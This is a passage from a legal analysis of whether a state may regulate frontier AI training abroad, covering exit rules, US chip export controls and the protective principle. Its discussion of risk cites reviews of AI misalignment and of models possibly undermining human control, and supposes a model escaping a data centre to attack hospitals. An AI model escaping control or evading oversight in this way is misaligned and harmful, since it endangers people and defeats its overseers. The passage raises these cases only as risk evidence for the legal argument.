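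States already control some company departures. In *Daily Mail* (1988), a British company wanted to move its central management to the Netherlands for tax reasons. British law required the Treasury's consent, and the European Court of Justice held that the company had no right under the Community treaty to move its management abroad while remaining a British company. Many states also charge departing companies an exit tax on gains they have already built up. But an exit tax covers only the past, and A wants to control what the company will do later in another country.

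Since 2004, American tax law has treated some foreign companies as American if they took over a US company, that company's former shareholders hold at least 80% of the new parent, and the group does little business in its new home country. A could write a similar rule into its halt statute. The rule would depend on a company's history as well as its ownership, which would give A a better argument for a genuine connection than control alone. Foreign governments may tolerate it less readily than a tax rule, because a company can pay taxes to two states but cannot obey both if one orders it to stop a training run and the other orders it to continue.

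A could also argue that the company moved only to escape the statute. In *Barcelona Traction*, the judges noted that courts sometimes look behind a company's separate identity to prevent it from evading legal obligations. This argument is quite strong if the company reincorporates a week after A passes the statute and continues the same run with the same owners and staff. It is weaker if the company moves before there is a statute or has other good reasons to move. Choosing a more convenient law is not always an abuse. In *Centros* (1999), the European Court of Justice allowed a Danish couple to register their company in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule, although the company did no business in Britain.

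The connection should also fade with time. A has a respectable claim over a training run that the company planned in A and started just after it left. A's claim is much weaker ten years later, when the company may have new owners, new staff and a model that shares nothing with the old ones.

Even a valid promise may be difficult to enforce in C, whose courts could treat the claim as an attempt to enforce A's public law. A could instead require the company to leave a deposit, which A would keep if the company broke its promise. In the earlier illustration, a new model brought a $7 billion profit, so losing a $1 billion deposit would not make the run unprofitable. Losing a deposit of more than $7 billion might, but few young companies could pay that much, and for the rest the condition would amount to a ban on leaving.

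The founders might also get around the promise by resigning and starting a new company in C. If they are citizens of A, A could bind them personally. It could also forbid the old company to sell its code or weights to anyone who has not made the same promise, but it could not easily stop people from using what they had learned.

A's greatest loss may be the companies that never incorporate there. Schaefer warns that if China is too strict with companies that leave, founders may avoid starting there. China nevertheless issued new rules on outbound investment in July 2026, after the Manus order. A smaller country would risk losing more founders, because they can more easily do without its market and engineers. An exit condition that applied only to companies already training near the threshold would deter fewer founders, though some would still leave before reaching the threshold.

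## US rules that follow AI chips abroad

The company in the running example can leave A with its engineers, but it still needs thousands of advanced chips, most of which US firms design. The United States uses this dependence to control who may have the chips and, increasingly, who may rent time on them. Its rules apply even to chips that have never been in the country.

### Re-exports and foreign-made goods

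Most export laws apply when goods leave the country, but US law also covers what happens to them later. It covers re-exports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes in an item's user or use within a foreign country. If a data centre in one foreign country sells its American chips to a company in another, it may need a licence from BIS, the US export-control bureau. The data centre may need one even if the chips stay where they are and only their use changes.

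The statute behind these powers covers items "subject to U.S. jurisdiction", in the words of BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS's regulations apply that phrase to everything in the United States, to American goods anywhere, and to foreign goods if controlled American components make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25%. These definitions bind American courts, but they don't determine whether international law allows the United States to claim this jurisdiction.

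The regulations also cover some goods with no American components. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item falls under US export law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or made it in a factory whose main equipment is itself a product of such technology. The version for AI chips, which BIS restated in its *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025, covers only items that meet both a product test and a destination test.

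BIS wants this rule for chips like Nvidia's. Nvidia designs them in California, but TSMC makes many of them in Taiwan, and a finished chip can travel from there to Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS can still require a licence because TSMC relies on American machines and software.

In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips made for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Seagate kept selling hard drives it made abroad to Huawei, and in 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty. BIS could collect the penalty because Seagate runs its business from California. TSMC obeyed without a penalty, probably because it could not easily replace its American suppliers and customers.

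### From the headquarters test to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS began restricting advanced AI chips for China in October 2022, but a Chinese company could still have them delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), suppliers have needed a licence since 17 November 2023 to send the chips to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This includes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

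The subsidiary could still rent chips from someone else. BIS had taken the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a computation, and the chips do not move.

In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. It also controlled exports of model weights for the first time, covering unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new foreign direct product rule extended this control to weights produced abroad on chips already subject to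 US export law.

This was the boldest part of the rule for jurisdiction over AI training. It treated the data centre like a factory and the weights like its product. If the company in the running example had trained a model in B with no Americans on its team, the weights might still have fallen under US law because of the chips. But the rule controlled where the weights went, not the training, so a company that kept them in its own data centre in B would have had nothing to export.

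BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. This left exporters unsure about the headquarters test, which the rule had moved to a different provision. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the test still applied everywhere outside the United States.

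"Until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using or servicing their chips. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), this includes operators of data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. But the guidance does not define a bona fide operator, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out, so an operator cannot be sure it qualifies.

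### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Congress considered giving BIS authority over remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), an interim final rule, took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions.

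The rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to a significant volume of computing power. The same headquarters test determines which companies count as Chinese, and the rule applies equally to companies from Macau and other embargoed countries. BIS decides each application on its merits. Recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

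The data centre can be in any foreign country, because the rule's text covers data centres "wherever located". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes them as being in embargoed countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The chips in the running example perform 10^15 operations a second, or 1,000 trillion. If these are 16-bit operations, each chip scores

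1,000 × 16 = 16,000,

so a Chinese customer would reach the threshold with 750 of them. It would need more than four years to complete a run of 10^26 operations on that many chips. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. BIS also adds up the chips in linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work across several connected sites.

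If a data centre starts serving such a customer after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. BIS can require this because it defines an in-country transfer to include a change of use. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence "or face future export restrictions".

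The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. BIS warns that it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

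### Can a chip carry jurisdiction with it?

When a firm ships a chip from California or Nvidia sends a design to Taiwan, the United States has territorial jurisdiction and can refuse the export or attach conditions to it. But if a company in B later resells the finished chip to a company in D, the resale takes place entirely outside the United States. The United States could argue that it is only enforcing a condition of the original export. That argument is reasonable for a chip that left California last month under a licence, but weaker for a chip made in Taiwan, because that chip was never exported from the United States.

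The United States could instead base jurisdiction on the chip's American origin. The usual objection, which the European Community made in the 1982 pipeline dispute, is that goods have no nationality. A ship has a nationality because a state registers it and takes responsibility for it, but no state registers chips, and chips cannot owe a state allegiance as citizens do.

Basing jurisdiction on technology alone also raises a practical problem, because several countries contribute to an advanced AI chip. It may be designed in the United States, manufactured in Taiwan and fitted with South Korean memory, and its maker needs Dutch machines to print the circuits. The Netherlands could then require a data centre in Texas to get a Dutch licence before taking on a new customer. The US government would be unlikely to agree to that. China has already adopted a similar rule for foreign goods that contain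 Chinese rare earths.

Defenders of the American rules reply that other states have acquiesced in them. In international law, a state's silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances called for a protest. The United States has controlled re-exports since the early Cold War, and foreign companies routinely apply for its licences without their governments objecting. This argument is fairly good for American-made goods but less convincing for the foreign direct product rule, whose broad versions are recent and have drawn repeated protests from China. A licence application also shows only that a company wants the chips, and its government may be silent because it wants them too.

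BIS has also been careful with allies. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to more foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and several other countries. These exemptions make it harder to tell what controls those governments would have accepted.

### Consent to American rules

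Buyers of American chips usually promise in the sale contract to obey US export law. According to JD Supra, the Diffusion Rule would also have required the buyers of some shipments to certify that they would not transfer the chips, including by renting out access to them, outside a group of approved countries.

A buyer that breaks such a promise can hardly claim that the American rules surprised it. But the November rule also covers later owners and operators who made no promise, and a contract binds only its parties. A company in B also cannot waive B's right to regulate what happens on B's territory.

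Consent is more persuasive when it comes from the host state. When Switzerland refused to let Germany send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine in 2022, Germany complied because it had promised not to re-export the ammunition without Swiss approval. The United States has sought similar promises for AI chips. The 2024 BIS rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* lets approved data centres abroad receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country must also assure the US government that the technology will be "safe and secure". If host state B gave such an assurance, the United States would not need to rely on the nationality of goods.

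### Effects and security

BIS justifies the November rule by the danger that Chinese companies will train models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage or disinformation. As a claim to jurisdiction based on effects, this has the same weakness as A's halt statute, since the harm is uncertain and depends on what other people do with the model. It would also support broader jurisdiction than BIS claims, because if the effects of a training run were enough, it would not matter whether the chips were American.

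The protective principle fits better, because the stated aim is national security. But the rule applies to customers because of where they are headquartered, without evidence that a particular training run threatens the United States. Since January 2026, BIS has also been willing to consider licences for some advanced chips going to China itself (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). This change makes it harder to argue that every large Chinese customer endangers a fundamental interest, although a government can reasonably accept a limited supply under conditions and still fear an unlimited one.

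The legal basis is therefore strong for an American-made chip whose buyer promised not to resell it, and weak for a Taiwanese-made chip whose holder made no such promise. However, the United States often does not need jurisdiction over the foreign company. If it forbids Nvidia to supply a data centre because of the data centre's customers, it is regulating an American company. It needs a basis for jurisdiction over the foreign operator only when it tries to punish the operator for its conduct in B.

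### The chips in state B

The November rule would cover the running example only if C were China or another embargoed country. Otherwise, the United States would need a new rule requiring a licence for any chips meant for a training run above the compute threshold, whoever the customer was. State A could copy this method only if its own companies supplied something chipmakers could not easily replace. The Netherlands could probably do this, but most states could not.

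Such a rule would work best before the data centre opened, because the chips might never arrive without a licence. Once ten thousand of them are running in B, they can keep working without further US approval. BIS could declare the prohibited training a new use and require a licence for it, but its officials could not enter the data centre to shut down the chips.

A general prohibition in BIS's regulations forbids anyone to use or service an item, such as a smuggled chip, if they know that someone has broken the export rules with it. This is why the May 2026 guidance had to reassure data centre operators. An engineer in B who knowingly trained a model on smuggled chips would be breaking US law, even if she were a citizen of B and her work were legal there. This is the closest US export law comes to forbidding training abroad. However, the United States would have little authority under international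 law to punish her unless it could rely on the protective principle.

The owner of chips that arrived lawfully can object that it bought them for a use that was legal at the time. In the November rule, BIS gave existing operators 90 days and mentioned the loss of future supplies as the penalty for them. Even so, Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier chip rentals to Chinese companies "contestable".

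BIS can also put an operator on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. The operator would lose access to new chips, replacement parts and much of its technical support. Suppose it has ten thousand chips and 5% fail each year. It would lose about 170 during a four-month training run, which would slow the run only slightly. After three years without replacements, it would have lost about 1,400, and the rest would be out of date.

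The threat's effect therefore depends on the operator's plans. A cloud company with many customers might cancel the developer's contract to protect its supply of new chips. A developer that had built the data centre itself for a single training run would have much less to lose.

### Hardware without American content

The operator could instead buy chips from China. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known alternative, but BIS thinks they may also fall under US law. In May 2025, BIS announced that using them anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then changed the wording to a warning about the risk. It suspected that the manufacturers had used American technology without a licence. On that theory, a company in B could break US law by using a Chinese chip bought from a Chinese seller.

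The foreign direct product rule would not apply to chips made without American design software, technology or equipment. The United States would have no jurisdiction over those chips, but it could still regulate Americans who worked on the project.

Strict controls give foreign buyers a reason to look for hardware without controlled American parts. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms-export rules in 1999, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began offering satellites advertised as free of such parts, and China launched several of them. An American supplier later admitted that some of its components in those satellites had needed US licences.

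Replacing American technology in AI chips is probably harder, because the design software and factory equipment would have to change as well as the parts. But any manufacturer that succeeds can supply a data centre in B without US permission, and the United States cannot regain a claim to jurisdiction based on origin by rewriting its rules.

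## The protective principle and catastrophic risk

Suppose the data centre in B runs on chips made without American technology, and the company, its owners and its engineers have no remaining ties to A. The company keeps the model to itself. State A could then claim authority over the training only because of the danger. The protective principle comes closest to allowing this. It lets a state apply its law to foreigners abroad who direct their conduct against its security or another of its fundamental interests.

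### Spies and counterfeiters

A state needs this power because other states may have no reason to protect it. If a gang in B prints A's banknotes, A's currency suffers, but B's police may have more pressing crimes to solve. A Texas court reasoned similarly in 1882 when it upheld a conviction for forging Texas land titles in Louisiana. The judge thought Louisiana would rarely, if ever, prosecute such a forger, according to Harvard Research's *Jurisdiction with Respect to Crime*, a draft treaty with commentary that a group of American lawyers published in 1935.

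Most states accept that the principle covers a few specific offences. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (4th) § 412 Jurisdiction Based on the Protective Principle* gives as examples espionage, certain acts of terrorism, the murder of government officials, counterfeiting, forging official documents, lying under oath to consuls, and conspiring to break immigration or customs laws. The section confines the principle to the state's security and "a limited class of other fundamental state interests". The 1987 version lacked the word "fundamental", so the newer wording is, if anything, stricter.

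One advantage of the protective principle over the effects doctrine is that the regulating state does not have to show any effect on its territory, as Resar points out in *Self-Protection in World Society*, a 2025 note in the Yale Law Journal. The state can prosecute a spy who photographed the wrong documents, or a counterfeiter whose money never circulated.

### The Harvard Draft and guaranteed liberties

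Article 7 of the Harvard Draft gives a state jurisdiction over a foreigner's crime abroad "against the security, territorial integrity or political independence of that State". Such crimes would include a plot to overthrow the state's government. The article makes an exception if the foreigner was exercising a "liberty guaranteed" to him by the law of the place where he acted.

The drafters had recent abuses in mind. In 1919 a French military court sentenced Captain Urios, a Spanish merchant seaman, to twenty years in prison for corresponding with France's enemies while he was in Spain. The drafters thought such claims of jurisdiction went beyond what international law permitted.

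The drafters' exception applies only if local law positively protects the act. If state B merely has no law against plotting a coup in state A, people who plot one from B have no defence, because otherwise the protective principle would be useless where A needs it most. But if B's constitution, legislation or leading judgments guarantee the freedom to do what the accused did, that guarantee is a complete defence. The drafters were thinking of freedoms such as speech and assembly. They thought it unfair to punish someone for relying on such a guarantee when any blame belonged to the state that gave it.

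The draft never became a treaty, and its drafters described the exception as a compromise rather than a statement of existing practice. B could cite the exception as a sensible limit but not as a binding rule.

### Drug smugglers, terrorists and a proposed test

Governments have since used the principle much more widely. Some American courts have relied on it to apply US drug laws to smugglers on foreign vessels on the high seas, reasoning that the drug trade threatens American security. These cases help A less than they might seem to, because the high seas have no host state and the American statute generally covers a foreign-flagged ship only if the flag state agrees.

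The United States has also used the principle to justify its laws against supporting foreign terrorist organisations, which prohibit even training their members to petition the United Nations. It has used the same principle to defend its sanctions on foreigners who trade with Iran. In 2016 it arrested a Turkish man on holiday in Florida over a deal with Iran that he had made in Turkey, where the deal was legal.

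Resar thinks the protective principle has spread because each state decides for itself which interests are essential. Resar proposes that a state should have to show two links. The first is between the conduct and the state's essential interests, and the best evidence for it is that many other states punish the same conduct when it happens abroad. If a threat is too new for other states to have done this, the state could point to negotiations with other governments, a close analogy with an accepted offence, or effects on its territory. The second is between the state and the accused, who might live or own property there, or have done something with reasonably foreseeable effects there.

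### The argument for AI training

To rely on the protective principle against the company in B, A would have to defend six premises:

1. A state may punish foreigners for conduct abroad that is directed against its fundamental interests.
2. The survival of its population is one of those interests.
3. The training endangers that survival to a sufficient degree.
4. Creating a grave risk can count as "directed against" a state even if nobody means it any harm.
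5. A danger that all states share is still a danger to this one.
6. The host state's permission does not prevent another state from punishing the training.

Nearly all governments accept that the protective principle lets a state punish foreign spies and counterfeiters. An opponent of extending it to AI training could argue that it covers only these crimes, because states accepted them one by one and have not accepted AI training as another. The opponent could also say that the principle would have no limit if a government could add any interest it liked.

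A can reply that the list of offences has grown before. The offences that the American Society of International Law (ASIL) takes from the 1987 Restatement do not include terrorism or the murder of officials, but the current Restatement includes both. Under Resar's test, A would do best to argue by analogy with terrorism and to consult other governments before prosecuting anyone.

### Is survival a protected interest?

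The offences accepted under the protective principle mostly protect the state as an institution, including its secrets, officials and currency. One could argue that the principle doesn't cover the deaths of ordinary residents, and that if it covered public health, a state could prosecute foreign cigarette makers.

A state cannot exist without people. In 1883, the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars, described the acts a state may punish as attacks on its "social existence" that endanger its security. The International Court of Justice referred in 1996 to every state's "fundamental right" to survival. It would be odd if a state could punish someone abroad for forging its passports but not for conduct that might kill most of its people. Cigarettes do not threaten a state's existence, although they kill many people.

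This reply covers only very large disasters. A would still survive as a state if a disaster killed 1% of its population. A could point out that terrorist attacks usually kill far fewer people and still fall under the protective principle. However, terrorists intend to kill, so this comparison helps A only if A can also show that the company's conduct is directed against A.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law obliges states to regulate AI as an existential threat and gives them a legal justification if someone challenges their restrictions. This supports the claim that survival is a fundamental interest. But a duty to protect people does not by itself extend a state's jurisdiction abroad. State A may have a duty to protect its residents from air pollution, but that does not entitle it to set State B's emission limits.

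### How dangerous is the training?

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considered it very unlikely that its models had severe and pervasive misalignment that it had failed to detect. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the models Anthropic had in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training methods, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

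A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the danger that AI will speed up AI research. It again found the risk from the July models low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The company in B could cite both reviews, since well-informed outsiders had found the current risk low. A could reply that a halt statute addresses the risk from the next model. If today's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, a training run meant to make a model more capable weakens the main reason for confidence. This seems to be A's best argument, though it shows only that the risk may rise, not by how much.

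Some people in the industry share A's concern. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. She also notes that some researchers and industry leaders now consider the danger of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slower development.

Experts' estimates of the risk differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, has put the risk below 0.01%.

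These figures are for AI as a whole, while A has to justify halting a particular run. Suppose there are 1,000 frontier runs in those thirty years and each is equally dangerous. If the total risk is 10%, the risk *p* from each run satisfies

1 − (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.1,

so *p* is about 1 in 10,000. For A's 50 million people, that means about 5,000 expected deaths per run. With LeCun's figure, the risk per run is below 1 in 10 million and the expected number of deaths is below 5. In reality, the later and more capable models would probably account for most of the danger, so the average understates the risk of some runs and overstates the risk of others.

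### Who judges the risk?

Better research might narrow this disagreement, but Cotra calls the science of how humans could lose control of AI "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and developers may have inadvertently trained their models to do well on the existing tests.

Much of the evidence is also secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR saw that evidence because Anthropic agreed to show it. State A would have no power to demand the company's files in State B, so it might have to decide with much less information.

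A would also be judging its own case. Resar finds a possible check in trade law, where panels have asked whether a measure is at least plausible as a protection of national security. Austria once defended its restrictions on penicillin imports as necessary for "defense reasons". A panel recommended removing them, partly because other countries managed without such restrictions.

By that standard, A could choose how cautious to be, but it would have to publish its evidence and explain why other governments had not reached the same conclusion. It could probably show that a very large training run poses a plausible danger, though not that a disaster is likely. A plausible danger should be enough if the project is aimed at A, because a state need not wait to see whether an enemy's plan will work. Otherwise, other states could reasonably ask A to show more than a plausible danger.

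### Danger without hostility

In ordinary English, conduct "directed against" a state is aimed at that state, so the phrase does not describe a company that trains a model for profit and hopes nobody in State A or elsewhere gets hurt.

But not all the accepted offences require hostility. A counterfeiter usually wants money and may have no opinion of the state whose banknotes he copies. Someone who lies to A's consul to get a visa may admire A. So A can argue that jurisdiction should depend on the threat to its interests, whatever the person's motives.

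The comparison is limited because the counterfeiter chose to copy A's banknotes and the visa applicant chose to deceive A's consul, whereas the company's engineers have not targeted A. Resar observes that if someone forges French currency in Spain, France or Spain might prosecute him, but Germany could not. In addition, none of the accepted offences covers mere carelessness.

State A could strengthen its position by warning the company. If A sends the company good evidence that the model could disable A's power grid, and the company continues without taking precautions, it is knowingly exposing A to a specific danger. In many legal systems, a person who knowingly takes an unjustified risk with other people's lives can be guilty of a serious crime without wanting to hurt anyone. Resar's test would also help A, because reasonably foreseeable effects can link the accused to the state. However,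 the evidence in the warning would have to be convincing, because otherwise a state could acquire jurisdiction over anyone just by sending a warning.

This is probably the weakest part of A's argument. The words "directed against" can be stretched to cover a specific danger that the company knowingly creates, but it is hard to stretch them to a general risk that the company sincerely believes is small.

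### A danger that every state shares

The protective principle exists partly because the host state may not care about harm to others. If an AI model could kill people everywhere, the host state's own population is also in danger, so the host state has its own reason to stop the training. An opponent of applying the principle here could add that conduct that threatens everyone equally is not directed against anyone in particular.

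State A can answer that a danger to its people does not shrink because other people face it as well. If someone poisons a river that flows through four countries, each has an interest in stopping them. State B may also be less careful than A, because B profits from the data centre. Courts have accepted that a state can share an interest with others and still protect it as its own. In 1958, Bavaria's highest court upheld a conviction for revealing, in a foreign country, secrets about allied forces stationed in West Germany.

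Resar argues that no state can deal with a truly global threat alone, and cites Resolution 1373, in which the UN Security Council responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by requiring all states to criminalise certain terrorist activities. A similar resolution on dangerous AI training would be far more effective than A's statute, but that does not prevent A from having jurisdiction before other states agree to one. A shared danger therefore seems compatible with the protective principle, although it makes it harder to show that the company directed its conduct against A.

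### Training that the host state allows

The state where the training takes place could object that it is legal there. For many crimes committed abroad, prosecution requires that the act also be a crime where it happened (double criminality), but laws based on the protective principle generally do not require this. The Institute of International Law confirmed in 1931 that a state may punish attacks on its security even if local criminal law does not cover them.

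The Harvard exception is a better argument for B, if the company can show that B guaranteed its freedom to train the model. An ordinary licence probably would not qualify, because it only gives permission that B can usually withdraw. A "right to compute" might qualify. In 2025, the US state of Montana passed a law that lets its government restrict the private use of computing resources only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. If B had a similar law, the company would have an arguable defence, though the exception for safety would weaken it.

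The Harvard draft also excluded punishment for acts that the local law required. The engineers would have a stronger defence if B ordered them to continue the run than if B merely allowed it.

Resar objects that the Harvard exception puts too heavy a burden on host states, which would have to pass laws protecting each freedom before another state attacked it. The criticism is fair, and some host states might also pass such laws only to attract developers. But it seems unjust to imprison an engineer for exercising a right that her own constitution guarantees, so A would do well to respect the exception even though it is not binding.

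### A covert project, a licensed run and an open release

If a group in B secretly trained a model to break into the computers that control A's power grid, A could punish the training as preparation for an attack, even if the model turned out to be useless. The group would be targeting A, and B is unlikely to guarantee a freedom to prepare sabotage. If B's government runs the project, A can still claim jurisdiction, as states do when they prosecute each other's spies, but B's officials may have immunity. Ordinary military research would be a harder case, since many armies develop weapons without a particular target.

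By contrast, A's claim over a commercial run licensed by B probably fails on the evidence of late 2026. A can show a plausible danger, but the company is not targeting A and can point to METR's finding that the risk from existing models was low. A's claim would be stronger if one of the company's earlier models had escaped and attacked hospitals in A, and the company then began a larger run without fixing the cause.

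In an open-weight release, the company publishes the model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. The company cannot take them back, and people who want to attack A can remove the model's safeguards. But publication is the kind of conduct the Harvard exception was meant to protect. In 2000, a US appeals court held that the American guarantee of free speech covers source code. Courts might treat weights differently, because people rarely read them to learn someone's ideas.

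Releasing a model to the whole world is not normally an act directed against State A. A would have a credible claim under the protective principle if the company knew that the model could defeat the security software used by A's government and published it without giving A time to fix the software. For most releases, A would do better to rely on the effects doctrine and to forbid people in A to download the weights.

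### The same claim from China

If A may punish foreign AI training because it endangers A's survival, China may make the same claim against OpenAI or Anthropic. China's argument might be stronger than A's, because American politicians often describe AI as a race against China. If a US laboratory also trained models for the American military, China could say that the work was directed against China in the ordinary sense.

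China could not arrest the laboratory's engineers in California, but it could charge them and request their extradition when they travelled to a third country. The United States did something similar in 2018, when it asked Canada to detain Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, as she changed planes in Vancouver. She faced fraud charges connected with American sanctions on Iran. China retaliated by arresting two Canadians, and the dispute lasted for years.

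According to Resar, China already has at least twelve statutes that apply abroad on the basis of the protective principle. Each new American or European claim would make it harder to object to those statutes. Broad claims may also become accepted practice if other states do not protest.

This is a good reason for caution, but it does not refute A's argument. If frontier training endangers every country, China's people have as much right to protection as A's. A state that has stopped its own developers loses little by accepting that others may claim the same power. But a state that bans only foreign runs while its own companies continue is probably trying to hold back its competitors, and other governments could reasonably refuse to cooperate. Neither the United States nor China could now make a convincing claim by this standard, since both allow their own companies to train frontier models.

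### Necessity and self-defence

State A might argue that it has to protect itself in an emergency, whatever the rules on jurisdiction. The doctrine of necessity can excuse a state for breaking an international obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The state must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and it cannot rely on necessity if it helped to cause the danger.

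In 1967, the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off the English coast, outside British territorial waters, and began spilling oil. After attempts to save the ship failed, Britain bombed it to burn the remaining oil. The UN's International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity.

A long training run is less clearly an emergency. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain enough. But it rejected Hungary's plea of necessity because the environmental dangers were still uncertain. The danger from the run in B is uncertain too. A would have a better case if a model had already escaped from the data centre and was attacking hospitals in A while B refused to act.

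Self-defence is even less suitable. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right to use force in response to an armed attack, and training a commercial model is not an armed attack. Some governments believe they may act before an attack begins, but even then they need good reason to expect one.

Neither doctrine gives A authority to legislate for people in B. Necessity might excuse A for disabling a server in B to stop an escaped model, but it would not make A's halt statute binding on the engineers there.

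Self-defence has a historical connection with the protective principle. Napoleonic France justified its early law on crimes committed abroad against the state as legitimate defence. In 2014 the lawyer Noah Bialostozky proposed treating protective jurisdiction as an excuse similar to necessity, available only when the threat is grave and imminent and the response is proportionate. Resar replies that governments can stretch the word "imminent" as easily as "essential interests", and that rules designed for war are a poor guide to everyday criminal law.

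Bialostozky's conditions would still be useful limits on prosecutions under a halt statute, but an excuse is a poor basis for the statute itself. The excuse lasts only as long as the emergency, whereas A might want to try an engineer years after the training run ended.

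## Universal jurisdiction over reckless AI development

The protective principle is hardest to use when a training run endangers every state but is aimed at none. Universal jurisdiction requires no link between the crime and the state that tries it, so a court in state A could try a citizen of state C for a crime she committed in state B, even if nobody in A was hurt. This seems to suit such a training run better, but universal jurisdiction covers very few crimes. The United States uses it to punish piracy, slavery, genocide and torture, among other offences, according to Transnational Litigation Blog.

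### Why any state may try a pirate

Lawyers give two reasons for universal jurisdiction, which lets any state try certain crimes. Some crimes are so terrible that every state has an interest in punishing them. Others might go unpunished because no state has the ordinary authority to prosecute them, or because the state that has it will not use it.

Piracy is subject to universal jurisdiction mostly because pirates rob ships on the high seas, which belong to no state. A robbery on land can be just as cruel, but the state where it happens can deal with it, so distant states have no claim to jurisdiction.

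Genocide and crimes against humanity usually happen on some state's territory, and other states may try them mainly because they are so grave. The lack of local enforcement matters here too, since the government in charge may have ordered the killings.

### Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. In May 1960 Israeli agents abducted him from Argentina and took him to Jerusalem, where a court convicted him on all fifteen counts and sentenced him to death, according to the International Crimes Database's *Attorney General v. Adolf Eichmann*.

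Eichmann's lawyer argued on appeal that only Germany could try him, since he was not an Israeli and had committed the crimes abroad. Israel's Supreme Court disagreed in the *Eichmann Appeals Judgement* (1962). The judges reasoned that every state could try a pirate because safety at sea was a vital interest of all states, and that this applied even more strongly to the murder of millions. They held that a state that tries such a person acts as the "organ and agent of the international community". Eichmann's lawyer had also asked West Germany to claim the case, and it had refused. The Israeli courts also relied on Israel's special connection with the Jewish people, so the case is not a pure example of universal jurisdiction.

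Universal jurisdiction lets a state try a suspect, but it does not let the state seize her on foreign soil. Argentina complained to the UN Security Council about Israel's abduction of Eichmann. In June 1960 the Council declared that such acts, if repeated, could endanger international peace, and asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. It did not tell Israel to send Eichmann back, and the two governments declared the dispute closed that August. According to Amnesty International's *Eichmann Supreme Court judgment*, the ruling is still significant, but its treatment of abduction has not held up.

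### The *Arrest Warrant* case

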